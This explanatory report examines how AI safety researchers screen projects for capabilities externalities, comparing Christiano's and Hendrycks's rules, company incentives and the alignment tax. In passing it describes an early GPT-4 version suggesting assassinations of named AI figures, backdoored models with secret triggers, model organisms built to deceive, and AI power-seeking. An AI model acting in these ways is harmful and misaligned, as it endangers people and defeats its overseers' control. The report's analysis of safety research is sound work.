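# Screening AI safety research for capabilities externalities: the rules of thumb and how well they work

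## What a capabilities externality is and why researchers screen for it

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody wanted them to have. Some of this research also makes AI systems better at ordinary work. Many safety researchers consider this a drawback, because they expect the worst dangers to come from systems that become very capable before anyone knows how to control them. So some of them ask how much a project will speed up AI development before they start or publish it, and they have developed rules of thumb for answering.

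General capabilities are the broadly useful abilities of an AI system, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following instructions. A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that affects people outside a transaction, like smoke from a factory. Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than it advances general capabilities.

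Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stop telling people false things about their medicines. It could train the chatbot on much more pharmacology so that it makes fewer mistakes. Patients would be safer, but the chatbot would also know more, and the same training recipe would probably make it better at law or engineering. The team could instead train the chatbot to admit when it is unsure, without adding to its knowledge. Patients would get much of the same protection, and the chatbot would be no more capable than before. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) make this distinction in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where they split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They say accuracy is plainly a general capability and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

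The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers three more terms that recur here. A benchmark is a standard test, usually scored with a number, for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by using people's ratings or preferences as its reward. Interpretability is research into how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

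### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, and that for something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

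Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to promote, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it early would reduce other risks. So the principle supports slowing AI down only when combined with a further claim about how speed affects safety.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied the principle to AI safety research in 2022, in a series of forum posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed it more fully the same year, citing Bostrom for the word "differentially". They were sorting papers within one field, which is much harder than sorting whole technologies as Bostrom had done, because the protective work and the risky work often use the same models and code.

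Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater intelligence can both help and harm safety. A smarter model avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage, either on its own or when people misuse it. For example, *Safety and General Capabilities*, a summary page from an AI safety textbook, says that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers and may also be better at deceiving people. A method's effect on overall safety is therefore unclear if it raises general capabilities along with a safety score, whereas the gain is much easier to believe if only the safety score rises. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that they do not think capabilities are bad in themselves.

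What counts as general? They mean performance on typical tasks, and they set aside the set of all mathematically definable tasks, since a well-known theorem rules out any method that does well across all of those. One question on the risk checklist they wrote for researchers spells the notion out. It covers:

- prediction, classification and estimating the state of a system;
- generating content and compressing data;
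- efficiency and scalability;
- carrying out clear instructions, and being helpful and informative;
- reasoning, planning and doing research;
- optimisation, supervised and self-supervised learning, and making decisions in sequence;
- recursive self-improvement, open-ended goals and access to the internet;
- anything similar.

The list is very broad. It includes helpfulness, and also following instructions, which is much of what developers mean by aligning a model (getting it to act as they intend). A researcher who took the list literally would find it hard to improve a chatbot in ways users would notice.

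### Four routes from safety work to capabilities

The simplest route is reuse, where other people apply a safety team's published technique to something else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that RLHF makes models better at summarising text as well as more likely to decline harmful requests. "AI safety via debate", which proposes a scheme for teaching AI systems complex human goals, also reports that the scheme could improve accuracy at classifying images. Techniques can also be reused in areas far from the original work. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it, makes image classifiers less accurate on normal pictures and requires more computation. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers used a form of it to improve language models, though they regard this as a one-off that is unlikely to lead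 to much further improvement.

Researchers who work out how a network does something may see how to build one that does it better. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 project on letting models take in longer texts, which its researchers said would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental advances have much effect overall, given how many people are trying to build more capable systems on purpose.

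A third way safety work can advance capabilities is by making AI products easier to sell. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* describes hypothetical household robots that kill babies while cleaning. Nobody could sell them until safety work removed the failure. Guest and colleagues add that revenue pays for training the next generation of models, and that a visible success draws in rivals, as when Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. More useful models also help with AI research. Better interpretability might help companies satisfy rules that require automated decisions to be explainable. Safety work can have these effects without making the model any smarter, so a team could find no change in general performance and still have hastened the next, more capable model.

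Benchmarks and elicitation can also advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika praise good benchmarks for making a research goal concrete and getting many people to work on it, and a benchmark has the same effect when it measures an ability that companies want. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, by prompting or light training. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a safety-motivated project that uses elicitation to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions with no answer key, as in philosophy. The project's backers expect it to help safety more than capabilities, and they may be right, but reasoning is on the 2022 list and anyone can copy a prompt that improves it.

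Guest and colleagues describe two further effects that have little to do with what a safety project discovers. Capabilities researchers may win money meant for safety by describing their work as safety research. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may also lead people to build it. Worry about large-scale risk was part of the reason the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started those companies. Screening individual research projects does not address this second effect.

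### Misuse of a safety technique is a different harm

People can also misuse a safety technique, which is easily confused with a capabilities externality. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb will also stop it from discussing history or politics. They report that China's internet regulator requires companies to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusing to talk about the Tiananmen Square massacre does not make a model better at reasoning or planning, so a screen for capabilities externalities would not flag the technique.

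A capabilities externality can occur without ill will, as when a well-meaning company uses a safety result to build a better product. Guest and colleagues therefore treat externalities and misuse separately, as the "relative progress problem" and the "bad principal problem" (the principal being whoever the system obeys). *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk. This assessment would supplement a capabilities screen but could not replace it.

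One piece of work can cause both harms. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only then ran a second round to make it harmless. Guest and colleagues quote an outside tester of the early version, who found that it would try to satisfy any request, however vile. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. The first round had made the model both more useful and more dangerous if misused. More training could deal with the danger, but nobody would expect it to remove the model's commercial value or the revenue that helps fund the next model.

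### The argument for screening

The case for screening has three premises, and they are not equally secure.

Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this by assuming that a race doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers then have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety research before developers replace them. They make less progress at each level and reach every later level knowing less than they otherwise would. If risk rises with capability, this leaves the world worse off.

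In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. "State risk" accumulates each month that a system of a given capability exists. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the gain is made. By itself, slowing down doesn't change step risk but increases state risk, because the same gains take more months. But it also gives safety knowledge time to grow, and that knowledge reduces both risks. So the first premise holds only if researchers use the extra time well enough to outweigh the longer exposure. Some people think they would use it badly, because safety research will be easier once there are more capable systems to study and to help with the work. Guest and colleagues reply that even so, safety will at some point have to advance faster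 than capabilities.

The speed of capabilities progress might matter less if safety research kept pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation may help safety less than capabilities because safety is harder to measure, though it also allows that rapid progress could shock governments into acting. The view that speed matters has plenty of support at present. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world could prepare, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to a report from the think tank IFP.

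*Safety work can cause some of the speed-up.* The four routes show how, and hardly anyone denies that it happens, but people disagree about how much. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has argued that incidental progress from safety research is a small part of total capabilities progress and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this as an example of a dangerous argument and maintains that the downsides are much larger than they look. If somebody else would have found the same thing six months later, the safety project has brought it forward by only six months, which makes the externality smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Even people who agree on its size still have to decide how much spillover to accept.

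Screening also assumes that researchers can tell in advance which projects will have capabilities externalities, and it needs this premise more than the other two. If these externalities are real and harmful but nobody can predict them, a screen stops useful safety projects about as readily as harmful ones, and the field loses safety work.

The third premise has little support. An early forum post, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, reported some consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about their effect on capabilities. Its author mostly agreed, but knew of nobody who had examined the question thoroughly, and suspected that people who wanted to continue their research might be reasoning towards a convenient answer. Guest and colleagues gave examples of work that should reduce risk a lot relative to the usefulness it adds, but their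 own reviewers sometimes disagreed with the choices. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more hopeful because they think researchers can measure the effect on capabilities. But researchers can't measure it until they have a working method, and by then they have already learned how to build it, so the main decision left is whether to publish.

The rest of this report tests this third premise. The following screens depend on it: asking whether AI companies would want the result, measuring safety and general performance separately, checking whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, favouring research areas thought not to advance capabilities, and working out what an idea would make possible.

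## How much spillover to accept

People have proposed three rules for deciding how much spillover is too much, and the answers differ a great deal.

This comparison of the rules uses three hypothetical projects, each scored on how far it advances safety and how far it advances general capabilities. Christiano suggests counting in units of labour, so that a unit of safety and a unit of capabilities take about the same effort to discover. A small, clean project scores (1, 0), meaning one unit of safety and none of capabilities. A large project scores (10, 1) and a mixed one (5, 5). The comparison also assumes that 3 of every 100 units produced by the whole AI field are safety and the other 97 are capabilities.

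Hendrycks wants researchers to keep capabilities externalities to a minimum. On a strict reading, only projects with no such externalities are acceptable. He acknowledges that researchers won't always meet this standard, but he wants them to have stronger incentives to try.

The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that people should judge alignment techniques by how much they improve the chance of success relative to how much closer they bring advanced AI, rather than sort them into two categories, because most practical techniques do both somewhat. The post gives no cut-off, but Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, derived one from a simple model in which things go well if the world's total safety research exceeds some fraction of its total capabilities research. Since nobody knows how much of either the world will need, the chance of success rises with the ratio of safety to capabilities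 research. A project therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than everyone else's. With the field at 3:97, the threshold is about 0.03, and all three projects are well above it.

Christiano instead scores a project as its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. He proposed this without committing to a value of X. With X = 2, the large project comes out well ahead, and the mixed one does more harm than good.

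| Project | Minimal externalities | Better ratio than the field | Safety − 2 × capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (1, 0) | accept | accept | 1 |
| Large (10, 1) | reject | accept | 8 |
| Mixed (5, 5) | reject | accept | −5 |

The ratio rule is extremely lenient while the field does so little safety work. A project that produced 1 unit of safety and 32 of capabilities would still pass, though it would score −63 on Christiano's rule. One reader of Carey's proposal pointed out that if the average AI researcher is doing a lot of harm, doing slightly less harm than average is not an achievement. Another thought a project should have to beat the ratio over the whole period, not just today's, because the world may turn sharply towards safety as the danger gets closer. Carey also thought some people should worry more than his rule implies, including those exploring self-improving AI and those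 whose forecasting work might reveal what drives AI progress.

All three rules amount to choosing a value of X. The ratio rule sets it at 3/97, or about 0.03. The minimal rule sets it so high that no amount of safety can make up for a unit of capabilities. Between these values, the mixed project is worth doing if X is below 1, and the large project beats the clean one if X is below 9. So a person who prefers the clean project to the large one either thinks X is above 9 or, like Hendrycks, doesn't trust the scores.

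### Hendrycks and Christiano on the working rule

The two argued about this in early 2023, in comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told an interviewer that work on capabilities and work on alignment were "almost the same thing". Christiano disagreed. He argued that what matters is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and that getting there faster doesn't help. But he also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid safety work that improves capabilities, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety for only small delays.

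Hendrycks replied that many topics improve safety without improving general performance, so researchers need not give up much. He agreed that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he didn't think researchers should choose projects by estimating that ratio. Philosophers distinguish what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. Drink-driving laws rely on the same distinction. The danger comes from impairment, but drivers who have been drinking are poor judges of it, so a fixed limit works better than asking them how they feel. Hendrycks thought safety researchers were in a similar position because they are uncertain, they compete with one another, there is a lot of money in making models superhuman, and they want to believe their own work is good. He also thought that a large number of researchers need a goal they can measure, and that if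 each may pursue a capability because it might reduce risk later, the distinction between safety and capabilities gradually disappears. He added that he might just be unusually risk-averse.

His worry about motivated reasoning has some support. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, criticises researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. A commenter there observed that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, which leaves people free to reach whichever conclusion they like. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends thinking in ratios, but expects that by default a person who joins OpenAI to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to acquaintances. It expects people with many ideas, who can drop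 one easily, to do better than people attached to a single big idea.

Christiano disagreed with Hendrycks. He thought a (10, 1) project was plainly better than a (1, 0) project, and said he had seen no "reasonable-looking botecs" (back-of-the-envelope calculations) that justified so much concern about externalities. He thought Hendrycks was treating the matter like a moral prohibition, and that most of the good reasons for moral prohibitions did not apply. They also disagreed about whether making AI more commercially valuable counts as advancing capabilities.

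Christiano was sympathetic to a narrower restriction, that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models in order to study their dangers sooner. Someone who does that is advancing capabilities on purpose, so the effect is larger. The research can also usually wait, because others will eventually build models of that size and the easy discoveries will still be there. By contrast, a researcher who avoids every topic with a capabilities externality may never do the work.

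Hendrycks also wants numbers, but from experiments. In other forum comments, posting as Dan H, he says that common sense is too unreliable to guide deep learning research and that he still doesn't understand why some of his own methods work. He therefore wants anyone who claims to advance safety more than capabilities to demonstrate it on a working method. Christiano's calculations are rougher, but a researcher can do them before starting a project.

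Motivated reasoning is a good reason to leave a margin for error, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. A funder could build the margin into the scores. Suppose researchers typically claim three times the safety benefit they deliver and acknowledge only a third of the externality. The large project's (10, 1) then becomes about (3.3, 3). The project does more harm than good if X is 2, roughly breaks even if X is 1.1, and is still clearly worthwhile if X is 0.3. So the choice of X matters even after a heavy correction for bias.

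### Christiano's estimate

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which argued that anyone advancing capabilities for the sake of alignment needs an overwhelming case. Christiano commented that a useful version of the post would have to be quantitative, and he sketched one with three inputs:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1–10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
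- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He used 10, which he considered conservative.

If safety researchers are 10% of the field, and each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher would, together they make capabilities progress about 1% faster. Multiplying by C gives a harm equal to 10% of the benefit of their safety work. If they are only 1% of the field, the harm is 1% of the benefit. Christiano concluded that externalities can be worth thinking about but shouldn't be a major consideration in choosing projects.

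C is above 1 because safety research isn't the only thing that needs time. Governments, companies and the public also have to adapt, and speeding up capabilities by a month gives them all a month less to do it. Christiano thought of C as the number of other efforts that matter about as much as safety research. He thought it had been much lower than 10 in the past, when little useful preparation was happening, and expected it to rise as the world began to respond.

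He saw B as the real disagreement. His impression was that many people in the safety community would put it near 1, and often near 10 for work they consider good alignment research. With the other inputs unchanged, the harm as a share of the benefit becomes:

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano agreed that B = 1 would make externalities worth thinking about and that B = 10 would make them a major consideration. B also matters more in practice than A and C because those are the same for every project at a given time, so a screen can only sort projects by B. In the labour units used above, B is a project's capabilities score divided by its safety score. It is 0 for the clean project, 0.1 for the large one and 1 for the mixed one, so Christiano was in effect assuming that typical safety work looks like the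 large project.

Someone in the earlier exchange with Hendrycks gave a reason to take high values of B seriously, even 10, which would mean that a safety researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much by accident as on purpose. They argued that people worried about advanced AI think harder than most about what it would look like and look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers". One such idea could outweigh hundreds of harmless projects. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field has consistently overrated such ideas compared with spending more money on scale. Where safety-minded people did speed up capabilities, he thought they did so mostly by training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and that they did this deliberately. His reply is reasonable for the average project, but it's weaker against the possibility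 that a few projects cause most of the harm, and a screen would most need to catch those few.

The estimate also gives a value for X. Safety is the smaller field, so a unit of safety work speeds up safety more than a unit of capabilities work speeds up capabilities. X is therefore roughly A times C, or between 0.1 and 1 on Christiano's figures. The X = 2 used above is stricter, whereas with his figures the mixed project at worst breaks even. The ratio rule follows if C is 1, meaning that speeding up both safety and capabilities by a month changes nothing.

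Soares makes an argument that would raise C. He thinks alignment research is largely serial, with each step depending on the one before, whereas many people can work on capabilities in parallel. If so, adding alignment researchers couldn't make up for lost months, even if each had an excellent ratio. Christiano disagrees and says Soares gives little evidence for this view.

Conjecture argued that progress builds on itself, so a small push now could bring catastrophe much closer. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that this is wrong if capabilities grow exponentially, because a push worth one month of progress then brings every later milestone forward by just one month. The post was defended with roughly this comparison: two billion dollars growing at 20% a year becomes about 12 billion after ten years. It does, but everything else has grown at the same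 rate in the meantime. The commenter's reply is correct, and it holds for any growth curve where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. Conjecture also warned that small accelerations by many researchers add up, which is true, but Christiano's estimate already counts the whole safety field.

Christiano thought safety researchers would regain some of the time they lose when a discovery speeds up AI. If a discovery makes AI look a year more advanced today, he guessed, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building hardware, raising investment and training people also take time. Safety researchers would get the other half-year later, when they have better systems to study. If time then is twice as valuable as time now, the discovery does no net harm. He still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably bad on balance.

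Many people who object to a project on these grounds may really doubt that it helps safety. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that RLHF contributes a lot to the kind of alignment companies need to sell a product, but not much to the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. If only one of the large project's ten units of safety is the kind that counts, it is really a (1, 1) project, and with X = 2 it does harm. Christiano thinks these critics should say that the work doesn't help, since it would be a poor use of time even with no externality.

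### What strict screening costs

Christiano thought that avoiding externalities would hinder safety research considerably. He guessed that giving up 30% of the possible topics would be at least two to four times worse than reducing all safety work by 30%, because the researchers who moved would crowd into the remaining topics, where others have already made the easiest discoveries and people would get in each other's way. Elsewhere he has warned that an alignment community that avoids every problem relevant to useful AI might do little engineering and then struggle to put its own proposals into practice.

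The multiplier is imprecise, since two to four times 30% is 60–120% and a field can't lose more than all of its output. But even the low end is far more than the 1–10% loss from externalities in his main estimate. Even if the abandoned topics caused every externality in the field, giving them up would save at most 10% of the value of safety work and lose about 60%. For the trade to break even, B would have to be 0.6 if A is 10%, or 6 if A is 1%.

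Christiano's view of the loss depends on the abandoned topics being hard to replace. Hendrycks and Woodside claimed in 2022 that more than a dozen lines of research had easily avoidable externalities. If those are as valuable as the topics researchers would leave, the loss could be much smaller than Christiano thinks. But requiring proof that a project has no externalities would set back safety research more than either side has in mind. One forum commenter compared such a rule to requiring renewable-energy researchers to show that their work emits no carbon, and predicted that alignment researchers would never get anything done.

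### How the inputs look now

The safety field has grown a lot since Christiano made his estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. If A really rose from 1.5% to 8.3% and nothing else changed, the harm from externalities rose from 1.5% to 8.3% of the benefit of safety work, because a larger safety field speeds up capabilities more in total and each new researcher adds proportionally less to safety.

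Those shares are probably too high as estimates of A, because they rest on a broad definition of safety and companies keep much of their capabilities research unpublished. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead, and estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, twice as many as in 2022. That would be 1% of the field if there were 60,000 AI researchers in the world, and 10% if there were 6,000. A total of 6,000 is hard to believe, since the same three conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, covers AI research more widely and finds that safety was still a tiny part of the total at the end of 2023, despite fast growth. Christiano's range of 1–10% still looks reasonable, though the top of it applies only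 on a broad definition of safety. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

Christiano also lowered his personal estimate of the harm to about 1% of the benefit because he believed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, with the rest coming from more computing power, experience with products, people learning the field and so on. The 30% is difficult for outsiders to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that developers of several of the most resource-intensive ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the dataset or how long training took. Without these figures, it is hard to say how much of a model's improvement came from computing power and how much from better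 ideas. But the correction only changes the answer by a factor of about three, while people's values for B differ by a factor of a hundred. If research accounted for all of the acceleration, the original 1–10% would apply.

C is mostly a judgement about how valuable extra time is, so it can't be looked up. The AI Futures Project has called for a delay to 2040, so it would presumably choose a number well above 10. The following scores, calculated with A at 8% (close to the 2026 share of conference papers) and without the correction for computing power, show how much the choice matters. With C at 10, the large project scores 9.2 and the mixed one 1. With C at 30 they score 7.6 and −7, and with C at 100 they score 2 and −35. The large project does more harm than good only if C exceeds 125, whereas the mixed project does so once C passes 12.5.

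## Asking whether AI companies would want the result

Few researchers can quantify a project's effects before they start it, so many ask instead whether an AI company would want the result. If so, they look for another project. Some do this to avoid harm, because a company that wants the result will put it into its products, and better products bring in money for the next model. Others think the company will probably pay its own staff to get the result, so a researcher with charitable funding should do something else.

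These two reasons for not doing the research partly cancel out. If a company would have solved a problem in March and an outside team solves it in January, the team has brought forward both the harm and the good by only two months. So a result that companies want does serious harm only if they would adopt it and would otherwise have taken a long time to find it.

### Woodside's criterion

Thomas Woodside, posting as TW123 on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a version of the need question. He thought that arguments about whether a company's research was really "alignment" or really "capabilities" often missed the point, because people mostly wanted to know whether the work deserved praise and recruits. He would ask instead whether the research has a shot at reducing existential risk from AI, and whether outside forces such as the market, the government, the public and social status in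 Silicon Valley already give people enough reason to do it. Research passes only if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

Research can pass even if a company wants it, as long as the company doesn't want it too much. A topic can also pass if other safety-minded people already work on it, since Woodside doesn't count them as an outside force. Harm is considered under the first condition, where bringing dangerous AI closer counts against a project's chance of reducing risk but doesn't rule the project out.

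It is hard to decide what counts as "enough". The AI researcher Andrew Critch made such judgements in 2020, when he gave ten research areas scores out of ten for how neglected they were and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. Work on keeping models reliable in unfamiliar conditions got 3 for 2020 and 1 for 2030, because companies can't release products without it. Preference learning, which teaches a model what people want, went from 1 to 0, and Critch noted that the advertising industry had always depended on it. Interpretability went from 6 to 2 because he expected companies to need it to develop products faster, although he rated it among the most helpful areas for preventing an existential catastrophe. So an area can pass the need test today and fail it a few years later without becoming less important.

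Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at incentives more systematically. They considered three reasons a company might do safety research: to protect its reputation, to comply with regulation, or to make its products more useful. They also sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, while honesty and power-seeking had three papers each. Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers build to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become much more interested in either topic.

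Their count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work. They point out that publishing safety research that also makes models more capable could help a company's competitors. If companies hold such research back for that reason, the count understates the work they want most. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and non-profits, so what companies choose to fund also matters more than it used to.

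### Three projects

The verdicts below are for a team that wants models to make fewer confident false claims, a team building a detector for hidden backdoors, and a team trying to make models less inclined to seek power.

| Project | Would companies adopt the result? | Would the work happen anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer confident falsehoods | Yes | Mostly, though perhaps not in public |
| Backdoor detector | Some would | Yes for planted backdoors, less so for other hidden behaviour |
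| Less power-seeking | Only a mild version | Mostly not |

Companies plainly want fewer confident falsehoods. Christiano told Hendrycks in 2023 that these errors were a major obstacle to many uses of AI, including anything Google might release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, however, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found little published company research on the problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities for high-stakes topics such as hallucinations (the usual name for confident falsehoods), misinformation, and medical or financial use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such topics, compared with 6% of the universities'.

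Keyword searches miss things, and companies may well be doing the work in private. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies have good commercial reasons not to look closely at problems that could deter customers, or not to publicise what they find. Commercial demand may therefore lead a few companies to solve a problem without sharing the solution or giving outsiders a way to check it. An outside team that publishes its work could still contribute something the market wouldn't have.

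Whether companies would want the result also depends on how the team does the research. In their 2022 survey of research areas, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended work on honesty, meaning that a model only outputs what it holds to be true. Part of this work is finding out what a model holds to be true, perhaps by examining its internal representations. Customers will pay for correct answers, but few ask for a way to catch a model that knowingly gives a false one. Hendrycks and Woodside list a criticism, which they don't necessarily agree with, that full honesty may not be commercially attractive because people could find such a model very unpleasant. They themselves saw one possible externality. A lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, and somebody could then use that knowledge.

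A model with a backdoor, also called a Trojan, behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and then it reliably misbehaves. Hendrycks and Woodside thought research on backdoors was unlikely to affect general capabilities, because the attacks are too specialised to be useful elsewhere and the defences are relevant to safety. Companies might still want a backdoor detector. A bank that buys a model from a supplier has good reason to check that nobody has tampered with it, and a supplier that offers this check will sell the model more easily.

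For the same reason, security firms would probably develop a detector for backdoors planted by criminals. Safety researchers hope for a tool that is harder to build, one that finds dangerous behaviour a model has picked up in training without anyone planting it. Another criticism in the survey is that a model might hide such behaviour very differently from a planted backdoor, so a tool that finds planted backdoors might miss it. Few customers would know to ask for the harder tool, so a safety team would add more by working on it than on the backdoor detector.

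The work on power-seeking looks best on both questions. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted models to avoid gaining more power than they need, and expected this to reduce general capabilities by default because it leaves a model with fewer options. Only a handful of people were working on it in 2022. A mild version would probably sell, since customers don't want an assistant that gives itself access to accounts it has no use for. But a strict version would make models less valuable, especially in war, and Hendrycks and Woodside include "What entity wants to limit its power?" in their list of criticisms. The team could therefore pass this screen easily and still produce something that nobody uses.

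### Commercial value and general capabilities

Christiano's point about falsehoods applies to much safety work. He argued that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any robustness research that improves practical systems will make products more valuable. (Robustness means that a model still works when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool it.) He thought interpretability often had some commercial value too. Researchers who avoided everything companies would find useful would have to avoid most of the problems in present-day systems.

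Hendrycks replied that he doesn't equate general capabilities with commercial value, since a model can become easier to sell without getting better at reasoning or planning. He accepted that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe and that this could make the danger arrive sooner, but he called the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought the same worry would apply to any discussion of existential risk, which may draw attention and investment to AI, and he didn't consider that a reason to keep quiet about the risk.

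Christiano complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, a definition he thought was far too fuzzy to justify avoiding research. So neither of them would reject a project merely because a company would like the result. They disagreed about projects that also improve general capabilities.

Hendrycks may have been too quick to call the commercial effect very small. If AI progress depends mainly on investment and computing power, as Christiano believes, a safety fix that opened up a large market could speed up progress more than a modest technical advance would. Most fixes don't open up a large market, though, and companies still decide what to do with the ones that could. Christiano gave the example of Anthropic, which trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic used it for research with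 almost no publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano thought people should object to companies deliberately generating hype, not to safety research that makes a product viable.

### Methods that companies don't want

If a safety method makes a model slower, more expensive or less useful, the companies that care least about safety will leave it out. This loss of performance or added cost is called an alignment tax, and it is negative when the safer system also performs better. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that there is so much money in powerful AI that companies will build it whatever safety researchers prefer. It concluded that a safety method that also improves the model is better than one that leaves capabilities alone, because even a careless company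 will use it to keep up with competitors.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes a similar case in financial terms. It defines an alignment tax as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI later but to lose money over the next 3–12 months. An alignment windfall is also expected to help with alignment, but to make the company money over that period. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so researchers can influence them by finding and publicizing new windfalls.

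On this view, a project is better if companies would want it. Many researchers seem at least open to the idea. When AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be stricter.

AE Studio's main example was RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their models more useful. AE Studio also suggested rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning rather than only for the final answer, and credited this method with safety gains in OpenAI's o1 models. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had trained o1 that way.

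Other commenters doubted that a method's safety benefits would stay tied to its usefulness. One described a method in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. The developer can have the agent check whether the action is ethical, whether it will work, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work, so a company in a hurry can drop the ethics check. AE Studio replied that in some techniques the improvement in capabilities is integral to how they work. The argument depends on this being true, because a method's popularity does nothing for safety if companies can take the useful part and leave the rest.

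Another commenter distinguished between two uses of "alignment tax", which can mean either how much less useful safety work makes AI on average or how much harder it is to build a safe, very powerful AI than a dangerous one. Safety work could make today's products more useful while the dangerous system remained easier to build. AE Studio agreed, and said it recommended only techniques powerful enough to make building safely the best strategy for anyone who wanted maximum capability. It also accepted that no robust technique of this kind existed yet, so its argument was mostly about what researchers should look for.

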